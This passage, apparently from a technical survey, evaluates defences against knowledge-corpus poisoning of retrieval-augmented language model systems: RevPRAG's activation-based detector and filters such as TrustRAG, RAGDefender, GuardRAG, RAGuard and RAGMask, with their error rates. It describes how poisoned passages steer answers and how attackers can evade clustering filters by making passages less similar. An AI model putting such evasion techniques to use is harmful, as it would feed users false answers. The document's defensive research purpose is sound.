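| RoBERTa classifier | 97.7% | 6.3% | 95.6% | 1.8% | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| Discern-and-Answer | 81.0% | 11.2% | 81.7% | 10.1% | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| RevPRAG | 98.6% | 0.9% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 97.8% | 1.1% |

The backdoor detectors transferred badly. Chain-of-Scrutiny did worse than guessing on HotpotQA, flagging a larger share of clean cases than of poisoned ones. MDP caught slightly more of the poisoned cases than RevPRAG on MS-MARCO, but it also flagged nearly one in five clean cases there and more than one in three on HotpotQA.

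Discern-and-Answer was the closest in purpose, but it missed about a fifth of the poisoned documents. Dekel and colleagues later tested the version that prompts a language model and found that it did little to stop attacks. With one poisoned document among five, it lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions only from 41% to 38%.

Factoscope and the RoBERTa classifier, by contrast, came close to RevPRAG's true-positive rate, RoBERTa within one to three points and Factoscope within three to four. On HotpotQA, the three detectors' false-positive rates are almost the same. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Tan and colleagues tested on 20% of 3,000 questions per dataset, half of them poisoned, or about 300 poisoned cases. RevPRAG's lead over RoBERTa on Natural Questions, 98.6% against 97.7%, is therefore about three cases.

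The detectors' false-alarm rates differ more clearly on the other two datasets. At the measured rates, an operator who investigated every alarm on 10,000 clean questions from Natural Questions would find about 90 false ones with RevPRAG, 330 with Factoscope and 630 with RoBERTa.

### How wide the gap was

Tan and colleagues were right that nobody had designed these five detectors for poisoned corpora, with the partial exception of Discern-and-Answer, and that RobustRAG and InstructRAG defend a system without identifying whether a particular answer is poisoned. But in late 2024 an operator with an open model could have adapted Factoscope, which already read the model's internal states and caught about 94% of the poison in Tan and colleagues' own test. An operator with a closed model could have tried a text classifier. Most of the remaining work was to apply such tools to corpus poisoning and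 measure the results.

Their other arguments, about the resources that existing defences need, vary in strength. The objection that these defences need additional language models is overstated for RobustRAG, which calls one model several times, and for InstructRAG, which by default uses the same model to write the explanations and to learn from them. Both need extra computation, but the operator does not have to install a second large model. The objection applies better to the RoBERTa classifier and Discern-and-Answer, although RoBERTa is small by current standards.

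The RevPRAG paper criticises Factoscope for its complexity. RevPRAG uses only the activations and drops Factoscope's other three signals, which cut the training time for each pass through the data from 92–101 seconds to 19–24. Checking one answer took about 2 milliseconds instead of 5 to 7. The faster training would help an operator who often retrains the detector for new attacks. The saving on each answer hardly matters, because an ordinary RAG system took more than 400 milliseconds to answer even a short question in tests by Xiang and colleagues.

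Timing is a stronger argument against the text classifiers than against Factoscope. A classifier checks documents before the model answers, so it may flag a false passage that the model would have ignored. RevPRAG detects signs that poison has affected the answer. But Factoscope also reads the model at the last token of the prompt, as RevPRAG does, and it also evaluates the answer that follows.

RevPRAG was the most accurate of the six overall. On all three datasets, its true positive rate was about three to four points higher than Factoscope's, and its false positive rate was between half a point and two and a half points lower. But the comparison used only one method of making poisoned documents, so it cannot show whether RevPRAG would keep that lead against an attacker who wrote them differently.

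## RevPRAG: judging an answer from the model's activations

RevPRAG is based on the hypothesis that a language model's activations differ in a recognisable way when it is about to give a poisoned answer. Tan and colleagues released the method in November 2024 and published it a year later in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Other researchers had already used activations to check whether a model's answers were factual and to detect when text in a prompt had diverted a model from its task. A model that answers "Fuji" must have different activations from one that answers "Everest", but a detector can work only if the activations for poisoned answers to different questions also have something in common.

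As a first check, Tan and colleagues averaged the activations of Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B across all layers while the models answered Natural Questions, then plotted the averages with t-SNE, which places similar cases close together in two dimensions. Correct and poisoned answers fell into visibly different groups. This only partly supports the hypothesis, because one group's prompts contained true documents and the other's contained documents written by an attacker. Any difference between the two kinds of document could have separated the groups.

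### Making examples by attacking the system

RevPRAG learns from labelled examples, which Tan and colleagues produced by attacking a RAG system with three known methods: Zou and colleagues' original attack, GARAG and PRCAP. GARAG makes small, typo-like changes to documents, and PRCAP alters individual tokens so that a text matches a set of questions more closely. The RAG system then answers each question from the poisoned corpus as usual.

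The training data includes only two outcomes. A case is labelled correct if the system retrieved accurate documents and the model answered correctly, and poisoned if the system retrieved poisoned documents and the model gave the target answer. These labels require no manual work because the benchmark supplies the correct answer and the attack supplies the target answer.

For each case, RevPRAG records the activations of the last token in the prompt. In the models tested, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so only the last token's activations can reflect the question and every retrieved document. The model also uses them to compute the first word of its answer. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token, so one case becomes a grid of about 131,000 numbers. These numbers are available before the model writes anything, so RevPRAG could in principle stop a poisoned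 answer before the user sees any of it.

Some activations are always much larger than others, and the next step puts them on a common scale. If an activation $a$ has the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ across the dataset, its normalised value is

$$a' = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an activation of 0.9 is standardised to 2. Tan and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test cases, so a little information about the test cases leaked into training. The leak is probably too small to matter much, but a working detector would have to use the values stored from its training data.

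### The triplet network

RevPRAG learns to convert each grid into an embedding, rather than to label it directly as a simple classifier would. It learns to place cases of the same kind close together and cases of different kinds far apart. These embeddings represent the model's internal state, unlike the retriever's, which represent texts.

The network that computes them is based on ResNet18, an 18-layer network designed to recognise images. It slides small filters over the grid of activations as it would over the pixels of a photograph, and can pick up patterns within and between layers.

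During training, the network receives cases in groups of three, called triplets. One case is the anchor, $a$. The positive, $p$, has the same label as the anchor, and the negative, $n$, has the other label. Three copies of the network with identical weights embed the three cases, and the triplet margin loss measures how badly they are placed:

$$L = \max\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m,\; 0\big).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, usually the straight-line distance, and $m$ is a fixed positive number called the margin. The loss is zero only if the negative is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive is.

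Suppose the anchor is the case in which poison made the model answer "Fuji". The positive is a poisoned answer to a question about rivers, and the negative is a correct "Everest". With a margin of 1 and invented distances, training might go like this:

| Stage | Distance to the other poisoned case | Distance to the correct case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Partway | 2 | 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5 |
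| End | 1 | 6 | 0, since 1 − 6 + 1 is negative |

Partway through training, the poisoned cases are closer to each other than to the correct one, but the gap is smaller than the margin, so the network keeps adjusting. Once the gap reaches the margin, this triplet no longer affects training. Over many triplets, the network has to find features that poisoned answers share across topics, such as mountains and rivers.

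### Labelling a new answer

RevPRAG judges a new answer by comparing its embedding with those of a set of labelled cases, called the support set. The answer receives the label of the nearest case. For example, if the closest poisoned case is at a distance of 1 and the closest correct case is at a distance of 5, RevPRAG flags the answer as poisoned. The support set normally holds 100 cases. Tan and colleagues tried sizes from 50 to 250 with Llama2-7B and found little difference.

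This rule has two practical drawbacks. It produces a label rather than a score, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to adjust. One could build a score from the two distances, but the published rates describe only one operating point. The rule also labels every answer, even if its activations are unlike anything in the support set. A new attack could produce such activations, and RevPRAG would still label the answer correct if the nearest support case was a correct one.

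### Results on five models

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on five models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They trained and tested the detector on each combination of model and dataset. For each question, the attacker inserted five poisoned documents and the system retrieved five documents.

| Model | Natural Questions: TPR | Natural Questions: FPR | HotpotQA: TPR | HotpotQA: FPR | MS-MARCO: TPR | MS-MARCO: FPR |
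|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.2% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 99.4% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 6.1% | 98.9% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.5% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 2.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98.6% | 0.9% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 97.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 98.9% | 1.9% | 97.0% | 7.0% | 99.3% | 2.5% |

The paper's summary gives a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate "close to 1%". The fifteen combinations average 98.4% and 2.0%, so the summary is about right on detection but slightly understates false alarms. It understates them much more for the two Llama 2 models on HotpotQA. At a false-positive rate of 7.0%, an operator would get 700 false alarms from every 10,000 clean questions that the model answered correctly.

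Most other changes to the set-up left the true-positive rate above 96%. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the models in each test.

| What Tan and colleagues varied | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (Contriever, Contriever-ms, DPR-mul or ANCE) | 96.6–99.9% | 0.1–7.5% |
| Retriever's similarity score (dot product or cosine) | 97.2–99.0% | 1.1–6.1% |
| Attack (the original, GARAG or PRCAP) | 96.1–98.6% | 1.2–6.1% |
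| Number of poisoned documents among five (one to five) | 96.3–99.5% | 0.4–6.1% |
| Open-ended questions in place of factual ones | 98.2–99.5% | 0.1–3.3% |

The false-positive rate is much less stable than the true-positive rate. With Llama2-7B on HotpotQA, switching the retriever from the dot product to cosine similarity lowered the false-positive rate from 6.1% to 1.1%. With Llama3-8B, the same switch raised it from 1.7% to 4.3%. There is no obvious reason for the opposite effects, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs. An operator should therefore expect a false-positive rate between 0% and 8% after training a detector, and should measure it.

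RevPRAG's most reassuring result comes from the test with fewer poisoned documents. With one poisoned document among the five, RevPRAG flagged 97.0% to 98.9% of poisoned answers and 2.2% to 4.9% of correct ones, so it evidently works even when most of the documents are clean. But these rates cover only successful attacks, and in Zou and colleagues' experiments a single poisoned document succeeded for only about half of the questions.

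For the open-ended test, Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, such as "how to make relationship last?" Such questions can be answered in many ways, so they counted an attack as successful if the answer's cosine similarity to the target answer exceeded a threshold. RevPRAG's good results on this test suggest that it doesn't depend on the model giving a one-word answer.

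### Results on an unfamiliar dataset

Real users ask questions that no training set covers. In the appendix, Tan and colleagues report training RevPRAG on two datasets and testing it on the third. Each table cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Test dataset | GPT2-XL | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 98.0% / 0.7% | 98.3% / 7.4% | 98.8% / 7.8% | 98.0% / 3.8% |
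| HotpotQA | 97.7% / 2.5% | 96.1% / 8.9% | 94.2% / 5.5% | 97.8% / 4.9% |
| MS-MARCO | 88.1% / 13.4% | 88.6% / 14.9% | 94.8% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 6.6% |

The paper describes this as strong generalisation, which is fair for Natural Questions with GPT2-XL but less so for MS-MARCO. When the Llama2-7B detector was trained on other data instead of MS-MARCO, the share of poisoned MS-MARCO answers it missed rose from 1.1% to 11.4%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 14.9%. Tan and colleagues attribute such losses to differences between the training and test data. A detector trained on encyclopedia articles may need new examples to work on MS-MARCO's web pages.

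Training on all three datasets together largely solved the problem for those three, with true-positive rates of 98.5% to 99.4% and false-positive rates of 0.7% to 3.5%. But all three consist of public question-answering data in English, and a hospital's or a law firm's files would differ from them more than the datasets differ from one another.

### Where in the model the signal lies

RevPRAG normally uses every layer, but Tan and colleagues also trained versions on subsets of the layers. Layers 0 to 5 gave true-positive rates above 97% and false-positive rates below 7% on HotpotQA with all the models. Later layers sometimes did worse. With layers 16 to 24 of Llama3-8B, the detector caught only 78.8% of the poisoned answers on Natural Questions and 86% on MS-MARCO.

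They then tried eight single layers of GPT2-XL, with these results on two of the datasets:

| Layer | Natural Questions: TPR | Natural Questions: FPR | HotpotQA: TPR | HotpotQA: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 0.7% | 98.4% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 1.7% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
| 22 | 98.4% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 0.6% |
| 29 | 99.6% | 0.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| 36 | 98.8% | 0.3% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
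| 41 | 99.2% | 1.7% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| 47 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.2% | 1.9% |

On Natural Questions, layer 0 alone separated poisoned from correct cases almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A language model has barely begun to process meaning at that depth and is unlikely to have settled on an answer. The detector may have been picking up surface features of the prompt, such as repeated words or its length. GPT-2 adds a position signal to every token at the input, so the last token's earliest activations depend on the prompt's length. On HotpotQA, layer 0 did little better than guessing while layers 15 and 22 did very well, so surface features probably don't account for everything. But a detector that learned surface features would score just as highly in the main tests as one that detected the influence of a false document.

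The collapse at layers 29 and 36 on HotpotQA looks more like a failure of training. Layers 22 and 47, on either side, caught about 99% of the poison there, and it would be odd for the signal to disappear and then return. Tan and colleagues mention that training converged more slowly with some of the deeper layers. They use all layers because the combination is more stable, though the best single layers sometimes beat it. Anyone who retrains RevPRAG would still be wise to test each new version on fresh cases before relying on it.

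### What "flexible and automated" means

Tan and colleagues call RevPRAG "a flexible and automated detection pipeline". Software can run the attack, check whether it worked, record the activations and train the network. The trained network then labels each answer without a person or a second language model.

When a new attack appears, an operator can update RevPRAG by running the attack against the system, collecting the activations from the successful cases and retraining the detector. Training is fast, so most of the time goes into generating thousands of answers.

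This flexibility requires a working copy of the new attack, which usually means somebody has already published it or been attacked with it. Automatic labelling also requires questions with known answers. Public benchmarks have them, but a company would have to write several hundred or several thousand about its own documents. A detector also works only with the model it was trained on, since another model has a different number of layers or activations, or uses them differently. Operators would have to repeat the whole procedure each time they replaced their model.

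### Attacks it has not seen

Retraining takes time, so an operator would want to know how well RevPRAG detects an attack that is missing from its training data. The paper doesn't test this. It reports results for each of the three attacks separately, presumably with a detector trained on that attack. The appendix changes the dataset between training and testing but never the attack. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a detector trained on fluent false passages would recognise documents full of odd tokens.

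An attacker who knows about the detector is an even harder case. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that releasing their code could lead to attacks adapted to RevPRAG, but say they could strengthen the method with more internal and external information. They also argue that it should be more robust than filters that use only the retrieved texts. They don't test either claim against an attacker who tries to keep the activations looking normal.

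Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, ran RevPRAG as a comparison for their own detector, which reads attention, and got much weaker results. Its AUROC was 0.753 on 2Wiki, 0.713 on HotpotQA and 0.741 on MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. Tan and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but their rates set a lower limit. A detector that catches 97.3% of poison at a false-positive rate of 1.7%, as RevPRAG did on HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, must have an AUROC of at least

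$$0.973 \times (1 - 0.017) \approx 0.956.$$

The gap between 0.956 and 0.713 on the same dataset is large, but the two tests measured different things. Ren and colleagues replaced two of the five retrieved documents with poisoned ones and counted every such case as poisoned, whether or not the attack changed the answer. RevPRAG trains only on successful attacks. Researchers may also tune a competing method less carefully than their own. The new result suggests that an operator who builds RevPRAG from the paper's description may not get 98%, though it doesn't refute the original result.

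Kumar and Sahaym found no public code for RevPRAG, so they could not determine whether the poisoned documents used to test it contained the target question word for word. Including the question would make those documents easier to tell from clean ones.

### Ordinary errors and failed attacks

The two training classes, correct answers and successful attacks, leave out much of what a RAG system produces. Without an attack, the system in Zou and colleagues' experiments answered 17% to 30% of questions incorrectly, depending on the dataset. Tan and colleagues measured the false-positive rates in RevPRAG's main table on correct answers only, so those rates would be the same even if the detector flagged every incorrect answer produced without an attack as poisoned.

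Tan and colleagues address this with a separate experiment, in which they trained a version of RevPRAG to tell the activations of hallucinated answers from those of poisoned ones. It flagged 97.3% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 6.9% of the hallucinations, so the two kinds of answer do seem to produce different activations. But nobody knows beforehand whether an unpoisoned answer is correct or hallucinated. An operator would need either one detector trained on all three kinds of answer or a rule for combining two detectors, and the published rates don't cover either approach.

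Unpoisoned documents can also be wrong or out of date, and true documents can contradict what the model learned in training. Such contradictions matter because supplying newer facts is one of the main purposes of RAG. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive since the model was trained. A page that names the new one overrides what the model learned, much as a false page about Fuji does. If RevPRAG has learned to recognise that conflict, it will raise an alarm when RAG is working as intended. Tan and colleagues' clean cases don't separate documents that update the model's knowledge from those that confirm it, so their results don't show whether this happens.

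RevPRAG also leaves out failed attacks. When the system retrieves a false document about Fuji but the model still answers "Everest", the user is not harmed, so it is reasonable not to flag the answer. But the operator loses a chance to find the document before it causes a wrong answer to another question. Ren and colleagues count detecting failed attempts as an advantage of their method. Tan and colleagues, whose stated aim is to protect users from poisoned answers, leave it to future work to distinguish more finely between answers.

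### Who could run it, and what happens after an alarm

Tan and colleagues accept that needing access to the model's internals is a limitation, but say that model providers could run the detector themselves as a service, which would increase their customers' trust.

The reply is partly right, since a provider already computes the activations and checking them takes almost no extra computation. But a provider serves thousands of customers with very different corpora and seldom has labelled attacks on any of them. A detector can perform poorly on a corpus unlike those it was trained on. On MS-MARCO, the false-positive rate reached 14.9% for a detector trained on the other datasets. Customers might have to supply their own examples or accept a detector that suits somebody else's documents better than theirs.

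RevPRAG also leaves the retrieved documents and the answer unchanged, so unlike some of the defences that tolerate poison, it cannot make a correct answer worse. But, as Tan and colleagues say, it detects poisoning without defending against it. After an alarm about "Fuji", the system could withhold the answer or attach a warning, but RevPRAG does not replace "Fuji" with "Everest".

RevPRAG also does not identify the document responsible. It reads the activations of one token, which combine the influence of the whole prompt, so it can flag the answer but not any of the five documents behind it. Someone still has to find the false document and delete it. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reading the reranker's activations instead. Its method picks out the suspicious passages and replaces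 them before the main model answers.

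## Filters that screen the retrieved documents

A document filter examines the retrieved documents before the model answers and removes any that look suspect. Unlike RevPRAG, it doesn't need access to the answering model's activations, so it works with closed commercial models. It can also log exactly which documents it removed, whereas RevPRAG's alarms don't identify the document responsible. Researchers have proposed many such filters since 2025. Most look either for documents that are too similar to one another or for odd features within a single document, and a few look for contradictions.

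### Documents that resemble one another

Poisoned documents written for the same question usually have similar embeddings, even when their wording differs enough that a hash-based filter misses them. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages on MS-MARCO, against 0.309 between clean ones. A filter can therefore group the retrieved documents by similarity and remove a group whose members are suspiciously similar.

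Suppose the system retrieves five documents for the question about the highest mountain, and the first three are poison.

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world. |
| B | The highest mountain in the world is Mount Fuji. |
| C | Mount Fuji is known as the highest mountain in the world. |
| D | Everest rises 8,849 metres above the sea, more than any other peak. |
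| E | Climbers from many countries visit Nepal each spring. |

The cosine similarities between their embeddings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| C | | | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| D | | | | 0.55 |

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means to sort the retrieved documents into two clusters. The algorithm places two centres among the documents' embeddings, assigns each document to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its documents. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Here it would put A, B and C in one cluster and D and E in the other.

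TrustRAG uses two fixed thresholds to judge whether a cluster is suspicious, 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures shared wording by the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A and B share "the highest mountain in the world", which is six of the nine words in each, so they score 6/9, or 0.67. A and D share only the word "the" and score about 0.10. All three pairs of poisoned documents are above both thresholds, so the filter would remove A, B and C, and the model would answer from D and E.

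RAGDefender, the filter that Kim and colleagues propose, first estimates how many documents are poisoned and then decides which ones. For questions that a single document can answer, it forms two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every document on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. It then picks out the five most important terms in the retrieved set with TF-IDF, a standard formula for weighting words, and counts the documents that contain more than half of those terms. If the set has $n$ documents, the smaller cluster has $m$, and $t$ documents are heavy in the important terms, the estimate is

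$$N = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } t \le n/2 \\ n - m & \text{if } t > n/2. \end{cases}$$

In the example, the important terms might be "Mount", "Fuji", "highest", "mountain" and "world". A, B and C contain all five terms and the others contain none, so $t$ is 3, which is more than half of the five documents. The smaller cluster has two documents, so the estimate is 5 − 2 = 3.

To choose which three documents to remove, RAGDefender takes the three most similar pairs, because three documents can form three pairs. It scores each document by summing its squared similarities in those pairs. The top pairs are A–B, B–C and A–C, so A scores 0.97² + 0.95² = 1.84, B scores 1.86 and C scores 1.82. D and E score 0, so the filter keeps them and removes A, B and C.

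Questions that need facts from several documents call for a different estimate, because the clean documents cover different subjects and don't cluster neatly. In slides on the method, Kim and colleagues count a document as suspect if its mean and median similarity to the others both exceed the corresponding values over all pairs. A, B and C qualify again, with means of 0.67 to 0.69 against 0.58 overall and medians of 0.72 to 0.74 against 0.51. The formula in the paper compares each document's median with the median of these medians, which at most half of the documents can exceed. It would count only A and B, so C would reach the model.

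In its own tests on Natural Questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro answering and four poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate from 89% to 2%. With RobustRAG the rate was still 69%, as one would expect of a method that votes across passages when most of them are poisoned. RAGDefender also needs no GPU and took about 0.8 seconds per question.

The filter is worse at keeping clean documents than at removing poisoned ones. Kim and colleagues report that, in a test with 20 poisoned and five clean passages, it caught 94% of the poisoned ones, or 18.8 on average, but estimated that 21.4 were poisoned. Because the filter removes as many passages as it estimates are poisoned, the other 2.6 it removed were clean, about half of the clean passages. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge inconsistent results when the system retrieves more than ten documents.

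### When only one document is poisoned

A clustering filter has little to detect if the attacker inserts only one document. This weakness is clear in the attack success rates from Zhou and colleagues' test of TrustRAG on Natural Questions, in which GPT-4o answered from five retrieved documents.

| Poisoned documents inserted | No defence | Clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 6% | 1% |
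| 4 | 69% | 15% | 3% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 4% |

Clustering made almost no difference when only one retrieved document was poisoned. Zhou and colleagues expected this and designed the ROUGE-L check to keep clean documents that happen to share a cluster with the poisoned one. They leave the poisoned document to a second stage, in which the answering model writes a short passage from memory, compares it with the retrieved documents, discards what conflicts, and decides which source to rely on.

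The second stage works well here partly because GPT-4o could already answer 76% of these questions correctly without any documents. What a model learned in training is much less useful for questions about a company's internal files or last week's news.

RAGDefender can make matters worse in this situation. For single-document questions, it always estimates that at least one document is poisoned, because the smaller cluster is never empty, so it removes something even from a clean set. Suppose the retrieved set contains one poisoned passage about Fuji, two similar passages about Everest and two irrelevant ones, and the estimate is correctly one. The filter then removes one of the two Everest passages, because they are the most similar pair, and keeps the Fuji passage.

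Kim and colleagues tested a single poisoned passage on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, and the attack succeeded for 20% of questions, the same rate as with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages. They also report that on Natural Questions with no poisoned passages, the filter kept the passage containing the answer 97% of the time. But each clean set for that dataset contained one passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so a set would seldom have included two clean passages that gave the same information.

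### When honest sources agree

A clustering filter can wrongly flag honest sources as a coordinated attack, because honest sources on the open web often say the same thing in similar words. For example, newspapers print the same agency report, and dozens of pages give the height of Everest in nearly identical sentences.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own clustering filter for this problem. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates (documents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to a higher-ranked one). It then sets a new clustering threshold for each question. It finds the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. This gap should separate the small distances of tightly grouped documents from the large distances of isolated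 ones. If the threshold exceeds about 0.70, a cap the team estimated from clean documents, GuardRAG forms no clusters.

Only clusters of at least three documents can come under suspicion. Each gets the score

$$S = r \times \log(|C| + 1) \times \frac{1}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the cluster's similarity to the question, $|C|$ is the number of documents in it, and $\sigma$ is their average distance from its centre. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score. The minimum size protects small groups of honest documents, but it also means that a group of one or two poisoned documents is safe unless it joins a larger cluster.

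Against five documents from the original attack, GuardRAG removed all the retrieved poisoned documents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% of them on MS-MARCO. It also wrongly removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the clean documents, respectively. The attack success rate, averaged over six answering models, was between 1% and 8%.

Jiao and colleagues then ran the filter on clean retrieved sets, to some of which they had added copies or paraphrases of correct passages.

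| Clean retrieved set | Clean documents removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.4% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases | 35.6% | 72% |

Removing extra copies did no harm because one copy always remained. The paraphrases passed the duplicate check but were similar enough to form a cluster, and accuracy dropped by 18 points without any attack.

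The same thing can happen during an attack, as one of their cases shows. The question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Of the ten retrieved documents, five were poisoned and gave the answer as Montgomery County, four were clean and correctly gave it as Lehigh County, and the tenth was an apartment listing. The largest gap between nearest-neighbour distances ran from 0.572 to 0.822, so the threshold was 0.697, just under the cap. At that threshold the first nine documents formed a single cluster, and GuardRAG removed them all. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, since the apartment listing didn't support that answer.

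The problem is hard to fix by adjusting a threshold, because passages about Macungie have similar embeddings whichever county they name. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing malicious coordination from legitimate agreement is still unsolved. The problem is probably worse in practice than on benchmarks, because many benchmark questions have only one relevant clean document.

In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested TrustRAG against the original attack and with no attack, and found that it removes a large number of clean documents.

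| Dataset | Miss rate under attack | False-positive rate under attack | False-positive rate without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.9% | 55.2% | 20.5% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.9% | 67.3% | 47.2% |
| HotpotQA | 1.6% | 68.6% | 33.1% |

Zhou and colleagues' own figures for the clustering stage are lower. With no attack and one of the three embedding models they tried, clustering removed 15% of clean documents on Natural Questions, 29% on MS-MARCO and 18% on HotpotQA. The two teams' results differ much more under attack. With three of five documents poisoned on Natural Questions, Zhou and colleagues found that clustering removed under 9% of the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues may have counted documents discarded by TrustRAG's second stage as well as by clustering. Their figures need confirmation from independent tests because they were testing a competitor to their own filter. Both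 teams still found that TrustRAG often removes clean documents when there is no attack.

An attacker can also partly evade these filters by making the poisoned passages less similar to one another. Jiao and colleagues tried an attack that used feedback from GuardRAG to select five such passages. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded for 23% of questions. In a similar test by Kim and colleagues, an attacker who minimised the similarity between passages succeeded for 15% of questions against RAGDefender, compared with 97% without a defence.

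### Odd features within one document

A filter that checks each document separately can catch a lone poisoned document, and it doesn't depend on how many honest sources agree. Cheng and colleagues take this approach in RAGuard, a name shared by several unrelated works. Their filter looks for uneven perplexity and for a suspiciously close match with the question.

Early tests of perplexity showed that averaging over a whole document can hide a short garbled stretch. RAGuard therefore splits each document in half and computes the log-perplexity of each half with GPT-2, a small, old language model. Suppose the first half, which contains tokens tuned to attract the retriever, scores 6.0, and the fluent second half scores 2.5. The average of 4.25 is unremarkable, but the gap of 3.5 between the halves is unusual, and the maximum of 6.0 may be too.

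To decide what counts as unusual, RAGuard samples 1,000 documents from the corpus and computes the same quantities for them. It flags a retrieved document if the gap falls in the highest or lowest 2.5% of the sample, or if either the maximum or the similarity to the question falls in the highest 2.5%. The system retrieves 15 documents, removes the flagged ones and passes on the best five that remain.

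The similarity test can't work exactly as the paper describes it. Almost all the documents in a random sample have nothing to do with the question. In a corpus of 2.7 million passages, the most similar 2.5% number about 67,000, and the 15 that the retriever returns would nearly always be among them. The filter would then flag all 15. It evidently didn't, so the team must have set the threshold in some other way.

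RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned documents on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA when tested against the retriever-tuned version of the original attack. Its false-positive rates were 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9%, far below those that Cheng and colleagues measured for TrustRAG.

Other figures in the paper raise doubts about these rates. A reduced version of the filter that uses only the perplexity gap and the similarity test has a reported false-positive rate of 40% on Natural Questions. The full filter adds a third test and flags a document if any of the three tests does, so its false-positive rate should be at least as high, yet the reported rate is 2.8%.

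Cheng and colleagues also had people rewrite the poisoned documents to make them hard to distinguish from clean text. RAGuard missed 1.7% of these on Natural Questions, a lower rate than for the original poisoned documents. A careful human rewrite should remove most of the unevenness that the perplexity tests rely on, and the similarity test alone missed 30% of the original poisoned documents. The paper doesn't explain which test caught the rewritten ones.

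The mathematical guarantee that comes with RAGuard offers little reassurance. It puts the share of correct answers at no less than $1 - e^{-ck}$, where $k$ is the number of documents passed on and

$$c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho\beta\right)^2 \rho\beta.$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the corpus and $\beta$ is the miss rate. With 500 poisoned documents among 2.7 million, a miss rate of 3.8% and $k$ = 5, the guaranteed accuracy is about 0.0003%. The guarantee gets weaker as the filter improves, because a lower miss rate makes $c$ smaller.

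Combining several tests is still reasonable, since each can catch poison that the others miss, though each also adds its own false alarms. Later filters such as *TRIS* (2026) apply checks in layers.

### Masking the words that attract the retriever

If an attacker has added words to make a document match a question, hiding those words should make the match much worse. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a filter called RAGMask. The filter first retrieves more documents than the system needs. It then masks a few tokens of each document at a time and recomputes the similarity to the question. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes those tokens. Finally, it ranks the cleaned documents again and keeps the best.

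Suppose someone pastes the question about the highest mountain into a bread recipe, and the recipe's similarity to that question is 0.80. Masking a line about flour lowers the similarity to 0.79, a drop within an allowance of, say, 0.10. Masking the pasted question lowers it to 0.35, so RAGMask removes those tokens and the recipe is no longer retrieved. A genuine page about Everest may also depend heavily on a few words, such as "highest mountain", but its other words still connect it to the subject.

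The companion method, RAGPart, works on embeddings instead of tokens. It splits each document into fragments, embeds each fragment separately, and averages the embeddings of every possible combination of a fixed size. The system searches with each set of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. With five fragments in combinations of three, there are

$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

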